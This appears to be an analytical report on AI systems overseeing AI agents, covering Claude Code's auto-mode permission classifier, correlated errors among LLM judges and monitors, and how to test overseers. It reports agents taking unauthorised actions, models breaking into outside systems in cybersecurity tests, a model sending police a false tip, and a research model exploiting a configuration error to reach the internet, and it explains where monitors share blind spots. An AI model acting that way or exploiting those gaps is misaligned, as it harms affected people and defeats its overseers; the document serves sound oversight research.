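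The best reason to keep a person involved is that users know their own work. A user who asks an agent to cancel some old jobs usually knows which jobs are hers, while the classifier has to infer it from her words. She might therefore make mistakes on different cases from the classifier, which would make the two more useful together. The August experiment could not measure this advantage because the testers were not working on their own projects and the planted commands were dangerous whatever the user had meant.

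Some unauthorised actions also never reach the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on similar vague requests. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier does not check, and 51 of those edits affected things the user had not authorised. For example, when the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent often edited the list of files directly. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of all unauthorised actions, and 70 per cent of those the classifier did check. A user approving each action by hand would at least have seen a prompt for the edits.

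Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their results, like those of Yang and colleagues, show how the classifier performs on hard cases but not how often those cases occur.

People and the classifier probably share at least one weakness, since both mainly judge the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the program's source code, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. A person who read only the commands would have had no more reason than the classifier to refuse them.

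### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It analysed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

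These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each involve serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares will be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though both modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

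Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different skills or given the agent different work. The AI model that rated the sessions could have missed some of the same dangers the classifier missed, which would make auto mode look safer than it was. The comparison's result is consistent with the experiment's, but it is much weaker evidence.

### Habitual approval and careful review

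The testers had no stake in the code. Someone who could lose a month of her own work might read an approval prompt more carefully than a person paid to complete a session. A programmer in a test environment may also reasonably assume that no command there can do much damage.

Even so, usage records suggest that many users don't review commands carefully either. Anthropic reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users resemble the factory workers who bypass the guard switches on their machines.

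The experiment therefore compares auto mode with habitual approval, not with careful review by an expert. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on critical systems. The August article still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic designed the experiment and sells the product that did well in it. An outside vendor recorded the testers' responses, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small design flaws to explain. But Anthropic chose the commands, and the tests with vague requests show how much that choice matters. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is safer than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. A command the classifier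 misses may also go unnoticed for longer, since Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Like the override rate for hospital alerts, this figure alone can't show whether people are being careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. The experiment is better evidence of careless approval because the researchers knew which commands people should have refused.

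People reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents for a whole task before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the purpose of the work, which the user knows better than any classifier.

However, many people who reject a plan may want a different design rather than have noticed a danger, since Anthropic's menu for a finished plan includes an option to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. To find out whether people catch more dangers in plans than in prompts, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with the commands.

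## How far AI models share one another's mistakes

A developer who wants a second check on an AI agent's commands can ask a person or another AI model. In Anthropic's experiment, people's errors correlated only weakly with the classifier's. A second model is cheaper than a person and doesn't tire, but it may miss the same commands as the first. Engineers met a similar problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make software safer by having separate programmers write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote.

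### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea, and its results supported Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then compared every program's output with that of a trusted reference program on a million random cases.

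Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line.

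Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent this kind of voting, objected that the students had worked too casually. He and his former students said that their own experiments, which used stricter methods, had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. Voting fails whenever most versions go wrong on the same case, and in their experiment different faults had often made programs fail on the same case. One participant with more than ten years' professional experience had written a program that failed on the same cases as the program of a student with no professional experience.

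A NASA-led team that included one of the critics then tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify this assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

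Voting still made the programs much more reliable, but the average group of three failed on about 40 cases in a million, compared with about one if the programs had failed independently.

### The same task for AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave the same specification to five AI coding agents, varying the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

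| | 27 programs by students | 48 programs by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Failures per million cases, average program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures per million cases, average group of three | about 40 | 131 |

The average agent's program failed about half as often as the average student's, but groups of three agents' programs failed about three times as often as groups of three students' programs. The students' programs failed together on more cases, but usually only two to four of them failed at once. Many of the agents' programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest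 circle that contains them.

Voting among the agents' programs therefore tended to prevent either every failure or very few. Of the possible groups of three, 68 per cent never failed, and the rest failed on an average of 416 cases each. These figures imply that about 18 of the 48 programs shared nearly all their failures, so a group containing at least two of them gained almost nothing from voting.

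Using different agents did not prevent this. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 per cent of those written by the same agent failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55 per cent of those written by different agents. The comparison with students covers only one task, and the two teams drew their random cases differently. It is still a rare example of people and AI systems doing the same work under nearly the same rules.

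### Choosing the same wrong answer

Writing a program is different from judging one, and most evidence on shared errors in judgement comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mainly through their recorded answers to multiple-choice questions. One collection, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In another collection, from the company Hugging Face, which covered 349 models and mostly used questions with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

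Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages apply only to questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how many such questions there were. That number matters for overseer models because they usually choose between two verdicts, such as "allow" and "block". With only two verdicts, two overseers that are both wrong about a command always give the same wrong verdict.

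Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions and allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 per cent, so they would agree on about 65 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

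Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. The researchers warn that people may rely more on AI oversight just as the overseers' blind spots become more alike.

Two overseers can share fewer misses even as their errors become more similar, because better models also make fewer errors. Suppose each overseer misses 10 per cent of breaches, and the correlation between their misses is 0.3. Then 3.7 per cent of breaches get past both. If better models each miss 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5, only 2.6 per cent get past both. But the second overseer now catches only 47 per cent of the breaches the first one misses, down from 63 per cent.

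### Judges that are lenient to similar models

Developers often use one AI model, called a judge, to mark another's answers. To avoid favouritism, they may choose a judge from a different company. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough by having nine judges mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84, partly because similar models were also more accurate. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

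For example, one large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a smaller Alibaba model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a Meta model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Meta model got 51 per cent right and the smaller Alibaba model 41 per cent.

A judge can make this mistake even if it doesn't prefer its own style. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking other models. If another model gave the same wrong answer as the judge, it was marked correct. Each judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken.

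Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation between similarity and leniency. To prove that similarity causes the leniency, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

### Nine judges on a thousand questions

The nine judges that Kohli found to be worth two effective votes came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the label most of them chose counted as correct.

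Each of the nine judges was wrong on between 28 and 36 per cent of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of those 51 pairs they also gave the same wrong label, so when the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

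A majority vote was correct on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, while the best single judge reached 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent by voting. On two further sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Earlier research had found that panels do better than single judges, but it compared the panels with the average judge. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may therefore still gain from a panel.

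People appear to share fewer errors than the models do on this task. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of sentences. By the same formula, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

The comparison favors people, however, because the correct label was whatever most of them chose. If most of them misread a sentence the same way, their mistake counted as the right answer, and any model that read the sentence properly was marked wrong. Kohli also drew the human votes at random from the pooled labels instead of tracking individual annotators, so any habits that particular annotators shared would not have appeared.

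### Internal states as a second source

A model's internal state may contain information that its answer leaves out. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether overseers would share fewer errors if they used this information. For each of 15 models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from the model's internal numbers whether a claim was true.

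After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, two models' answers jointly accepted 13.3 per cent of false claims. Two probes jointly accepted 9.1 per cent. Almost all of this improvement came from better accuracy. The share of false claims that both would have accepted if their errors were independent fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the extra share due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent. The probes' errors had a correlation of 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.25 for answers.

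Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose two models each judge two claims separately, "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have shared an error, because the claims contradict each other. In three of the data sets, this check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors shared by the models' answers, again after the correction for saying yes. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

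### Trick questions, wrong labels and unwritten rules

Models may share some errors because of how the tests are written. Exam questions often include a tempting wrong option, so a baseline that treats all wrong options as equally attractive makes models look more similar than they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that different models' wrong answers coincide up to 3.2 times as often as such a baseline predicts. The paper therefore measures how often other models choose the same wrong option, and counts a pair as similar only if the two agree more often than that.

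This correction is useful for finding out whether two particular models are unusually alike. A safety manager should be more cautious about applying it, because a mistake that every model makes is a shared weakness even if it is easy to make. An attacker who finds a wording that all the overseers classify as harmless can get past all of them.

Multiple-choice tests can also create error patterns unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern depended on a single small model and stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options.

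Models also share errors on questions that are not multiple-choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on estimating quantities and found that their errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when the calculation limited the influence of extreme values. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 per cent.

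Other checks also suggest that faulty labels and ambiguity only partly explain the shared errors. Kohli's panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. Gorbett and colleagues tested simple factual statements with almost no wrong labels and still found error correlations of 0.28 for answers and 0.36 for probes.

A harder problem is that human raters may follow unwritten rules. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with cheaper specialised judges on marking work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge made many of the same errors, usually by giving lower marks than people did. They may have shared a flaw from training, or they may have applied the criteria literally while people applied them generously, but the data could not show which. Kohli's judges may have disagreed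 with people in a similar way. On the 51 pairs that the whole panel got wrong, over half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", which people chose for only about a sixth of all pairs.

### Judging safety

Sentence pairs and exam questions are poor substitutes for safety violations, which are rare and may be deliberately disguised. Tests on harmful content are a closer match, and models disagree more on them. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta flagged 85 per cent of harmless content and missed 8 per cent of harmful content. OLMo-2, a small model, flagged 10 per cent of harmless content but missed 54 per cent of harmful content.

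These models make opposite mistakes mainly because one flags far more readily than the other. Blocking everything that either model flags would reduce misses to 8 per cent or less, but would also block at least 85 per cent of harmless content. A tester would have to set both models to the same false-alarm rate and compare their misses to find out whether they detect different dangers.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges often gave conflicting verdicts on the same text, and that the amount of disagreement depended on the safety criterion. They were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe financial advice. The study had no agreed correct answers, so it measured disagreement rather than error. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, and a developer can send the case to a person. Cases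 on which the judges agree matter most for correlated failure.

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan measured how strongly the verdicts of two judges of toxic content go together once the true label is taken into account. This "coupling" ranged from 0.44 to 0.57 for judges from the same developer and averaged 0.30 for judges from different ones. Judges of toxic content therefore share errors too, and the choice of developer made more difference here than in Kohli's test. For judges of summaries, the effect of sharing a developer varied. The coupling was 0.32 between Anthropic's models, 0.15 between Meta's and 0.10 between DeepSeek's two, compared with 0.11 between models from different developers.

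### What reduces shared errors

Using models from different developers usually helps, but rarely by much. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 coding problems and measured this benefit as a share of what voting would add if the programs failed independently. The result appears below with those for judges and probes.

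| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges of sentence pairs from different developers (Kohli) | Correlation of errors | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Probes on models from different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | Correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Judges of toxic content from different developers (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | Coupling | 0.44–0.57 | 0.30 |
| Five programs from several models instead of one (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of the possible gain from voting | 24% | 44% |
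| Judges that reason step by step before answering (Kohli) | Correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.46 |

A lower correlation may have little effect on the number of joint errors. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models. In Kohli's panel, the three most closely correlated pairs all came from different developers, and Anthropic's and Google's models had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

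The same holds for code. Nogueira and colleagues found that the best-matched pair of models achieved 69 per cent of the possible gain in groups of five. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, though this is partly because there were about twice as many edge-case tests.

Another approach is to accept the correlation and adjust for it when combining the votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues use a statistical model that learns, from unlabelled verdicts, which judges tend to agree on harmful content and which on harmless content. Suppose two of three judges usually agree when a post is harmless and disagree when it is harmful. If both call a post harmful and the third calls it harmless, a majority vote would block it, but the first two judges' agreement is evidence that the post is harmless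 and may outweigh their votes.

This method was more accurate than weighted voting that treats judges as independent. Accuracy rose from 69 to 79 per cent on toxic content, from 82 to 91 per cent on the relevance of search results and from 74 to 80 per cent on summaries. Kohli had less success with other methods. The reliable ones closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A method that used the measured correlations closed 21 per cent of the gap on one data set but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Learned patterns of agreement may also change when a developer updates one of the judges.

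When judges share a bias, a simpler remedy is to let a few of them overrule the rest. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that judged feedback on faulty student programs. They recognised over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Majority votes were used to estimate how much of a model's feedback was valid, and the estimates were wrong by up to 14.8 percentage points. Treating feedback as invalid whenever four of the 14 judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, and correcting for each judge's bias with human labels reduced it to 1.2.

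Those figures describe estimates of a model's overall quality, in which misses and false alarms can cancel out. Errors can't cancel out this way when an overseer has to block one particular command. The veto also requires at least four judges to flag the problem, so it can't correct an error that nearly all of them share.

Extra information can help even when models share mistakes. Claude Code's permission classifier made far fewer errors once Yang and colleagues added the rule that the user's request had left out. A second overseer that saw only the same incomplete request would also have had to guess what was missing, whichever company had trained it.

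## Which lessons carry over to AI systems that oversee AI

AI developers already use other models to do much of the checking of AI agents. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the permission prompt, would become the default in Claude Code and most of its Claude apps. Older fields have long used machines to do checks that people once did, but their practices for mechanical devices such as valves may not work for AI models.

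### The case for delegation

There is far more to check than people could read. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for more cases, it searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. People spending five minutes on each of these would have needed about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. Five minutes is a low estimate, because each run in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

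Software can also stop a harmful action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Someone who read the transcript the next morning could only deal with the consequences. Meta also points to wider coverage, saying its newer moderation systems handle languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while its earlier technology covered about 80 languages.

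Human checking is often weak. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier, which isn't subject to fatigue, blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, while people refused fewer than 14 per cent. An overseer model is worth using if it does better than the checking people would actually do, even if it isn't very good.

### The case for caution

An overseer can outperform people on average and still miss problems without anyone noticing. Goel and colleagues warn that different overseers may also increasingly share blind spots.

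Anthropic's first search for security incidents, in July, relied on an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts. The search gave no sign of failure, but it overlooked a set of transcripts from models that had internet access, including one of an attack in January. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A less serious case took 72 days to discover. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a small Claude model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among the times Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic had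 told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not prohibited submitting forms, so a monitor that only compared the model's actions with its instructions would have had nothing to flag.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip arrived on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police system had already marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but the police still called the delay unacceptable.

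People may also lose the ability to take over, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators in 1983. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, so users resume making decisions in the sessions where the classifier has blocked the most actions, perhaps after weeks without making any. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure this loss of skill because each tester took part in only one session, so the argument still depends on evidence from older fields.

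Both cases can be right, and if they are, a developer should let AI do most of the checking and spend scarce human time on finding what it misses. Five practices from older fields could help with that.

### Planting known violations

To proof-test an overseer model, a tester shows it commands known to be dangerous, without running them, and counts how many it allows. Anthropic describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode this way. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded and kept another set secret. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it was protecting.

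On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. For 1,000 attacks at the original miss rate, the changes seen on the secret set would mean about 60 new catches and 18 new misses. A retest using only the earlier misses would have shown the improvement but could not have revealed the new misses.

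A result is also more credible when the developer hasn't seen the test cases. Anthropic's new tooling blocked all the unintended actions in its October report, according to Bot Mutiny, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

Most of the effort in testing goes into writing new cases, because an unchanged model will give mostly the same verdicts on old ones. Repeating a test therefore adds less evidence than the number of attempts suggests. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each against agents in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on any of three Claude models succeeded. Ten attempts at one attack are largely the same test. If 72 independent attempts had all failed, the true success rate would very probably be below about 4 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent if all 720 had been independent.

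Closing a valve in a test is much like closing it in an emergency, but a planted violation represents only a danger that the tester has imagined. Before the security incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether its targets were real. Anthropic also warns that the classifier's 7 per cent miss rate does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Planted violations are therefore better for detecting a decline in an overseer's performance than for proving that it is safe.

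### How long a doubled miss rate stays hidden

Suppose a company plants 100 dangerous commands a week to test a monitor that normally misses 7 per cent of them. The monitor will miss about seven a week on average, but often as few as four or as many as ten by chance alone. The company decides to investigate whenever it misses 14 or more, which would happen by chance about once in 100 weeks.

Then the monitor's miss rate doubles to 14 per cent. Each weekly test has a 54 per cent chance of prompting an investigation, so the company notices after about two weeks on average. The table also shows results for a smaller sample and for a better monitor. In every row, chance alone would prompt an investigation less than once in 90 weeks.

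| Planted commands a week | Miss rate before and after | Misses that prompt an investigation | Average time to notice | Time for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7%, then 14% | 14 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 20 | 7%, then 14% | 5 | 7 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 100 | 1%, then 2% | 5 | 20 weeks | 58 weeks |

The more accurate monitor is harder to check because it makes so few errors that twice as many could still be mistaken for chance variation. After 58 weeks, its developer may well have replaced it.

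A large test on the day of an update would detect a change much sooner than weekly samples. With 500 planted commands, the first monitor would miss about 35 before the update and 70 after it. A threshold of 50 misses would detect the doubling more than 99 per cent of the time. Weekly samples are still useful for gradual changes with no obvious starting date.

Neither test helps if the planted commands leave out the kind of danger the monitor has started to miss. Suppose the monitor stops recognising one kind that makes up 7.5 per cent of real dangers. Its overall miss rate doubles, but if the company never plants that kind, the monitor will go on missing about seven commands a week and nothing will seem wrong.

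### Flag rates and changes of version

Counting how often an overseer flags something takes less work than planting test cases, because the system already records its flags. Comparing these counts year by year would have exposed the problem in Boston, where the thyroid reminder gradually stopped appearing. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode has blocked something in about 10 per cent of Claude Code sessions since mid-May. A sudden fall to 2 per cent would be a good reason to investigate.

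The count is much less sensitive to rare dangers. In the earlier example, auto mode checked 100,000 actions, correctly blocking 83 and wrongly blocking about 400. If it correctly blocked only half as many, the total would fall from about 483 to about 441. Chance alone could easily cause a drop that large, so a company that watched only the total might not notice that the classifier was catching half as many dangers.

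A change in the overseen model can also hide a change in the overseer. When Anthropic recreated one of its security incidents as a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time. A company that switched to one of the newer models would expect its overseer to flag fewer actions. If the overseer also began to miss harmful actions, the company could attribute the whole drop in flags to the new model's better behaviour.

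The company should therefore rerun its planted cases after any change to either model, the overseer's instructions or the policy it enforces. The retest should include harmless cases, because a new rule against submitting online forms, for example, might stop false police tips but also block an agent that a user has asked to book a table.

A company that rents an AI overseer may not know when the supplier has changed it, whereas a technician usually knows when someone has replaced a valve. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its own automatic reviewer, using the versions available on 17 July, and 5.83 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic published the results on 7 August and noted that OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer the week before, which could change the results.

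Retesting also delays useful updates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models until it could meet its own safety standards. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence slows releases.

### Overseers with different information

Adding a second overseer from another company may help little, since Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and were worth only about two independent votes. Giving overseers different information looks more promising. After Apollo's attacks, Anthropic let auto mode's classifier check whether code was about to be uploaded to a public or private location, because an upload that is routine in a private location can be a leak in a public one.

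Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have stopped the three main security incidents. Its classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. New monitors that examine transcripts afterwards would have missed one. Two monitors that each miss one incident together catch every incident only if they miss different ones, so a developer needs to check which incidents each one missed as well as how many.

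Each additional overseer costs money to run and adds false alarms of its own. A developer that uses a rival's model as its second overseer may also have to give that model access to confidential work.

The analogy with engineering is weakest on whether two safeguards will fail independently. Engineers have some reason to expect a gauge and a float switch to break separately, because they work by different physical means. The only way to know how often two language models err together is to measure it.

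Problems outside the overseers can also cause all of them to fail. The same partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a misconfiguration left each test connected to the internet. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests. Using different overseers helps little if one organisation's mistakes affect all of them, as happened with the devices at Buncefield.

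The most useful complement to an overseer model may therefore be ordinary software that makes no judgements. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and also monitors them. In September 2026 a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access anyway. The monitors detected this because they work differently from the barrier that failed.

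### Deciding what people should read

Even a selective overseer can flag more cases than people can review. Anthropic's first scan picked out only about 2 per cent of all transcripts, but that came to 9.2 million. A sensible limit starts from the time reviewers have. If five reviewers each read for six hours a day and need half an hour per case, they can review 60 cases a day. An overseer that makes 483 blocks a day would send them about eight times that number, so the company could let the agent respond to most blocks by trying a safer route and send people only the 60 most serious.

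Hospital alerts are a poor guide to this workload. A doctor can often deal with an alert in seconds, while a reviewer may have to reconstruct hours of an agent's work to understand one suspicious command.

Companies already reserve some decisions for people, as Meta does with legally required reports to the police. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes.

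For urgent dangers, OpenAI stops the work before involving people. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff. In a typical chemical plant, by contrast, an alarm alerts the operator before the automatic shutdown. Stopping first gives the reviewer time to read properly, but it can hold up a lot of work. After a research model got online in September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, 11 days later.

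OpenAI's halting system, Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of the most capable research models also stops, much as a spring closes a shutdown valve when the power fails. This protects against outages, but not against a monitor that keeps running and judges wrongly.

A developer should also not count on the human reviewer for much protection. HSE usually credits an operator who answers an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, but Anthropic's testers reduced the number of dangerous commands by a factor of only about 1.16. A developer could plant test cases in the reviewers' queue to measure how much protection the reviewers add, which would also give them practice.

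Sending people fewer cases means that nobody reads the rest. Random checks of unflagged actions are of limited help. In the auto mode example, about 17 dangerous actions would remain among some 99,500 unflagged ones. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would have only a 16 per cent chance of seeing any dangerous actions, and might overlook one after reading so many harmless ones.

### Appeals and reports from outside

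A driver's challenge helped expose the fault in England's motorway cameras, and people affected by an overseer model's decisions could provide similar warnings. Meta has kept user reports and appeals in its new system, and says that AI has cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80 per cent. This evidence is useful because the reports come from people, although the fall could also mean that some users have stopped reporting.

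Complaints are less useful for finding what an AI overseer has missed. A driver who gets a fine knows that a camera was involved, but the police in Philadelphia had little reason to suspect that an AI agent had sent the tip, because it had no name or contact details. If agents had to identify themselves when they contacted strangers, the recipients would at least know whom to tell about a problem.

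Outside investigators can help even before they start work. Anthropic found the January attack while preparing material for METR. Anthropic's agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a broader arrangement, announced in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment.

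Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who used to head the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, responded to Anthropic's October report by calling for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce does such work, so it has an interest in his recommendation, but Anthropic was slow to make its own discoveries, which supports his point.

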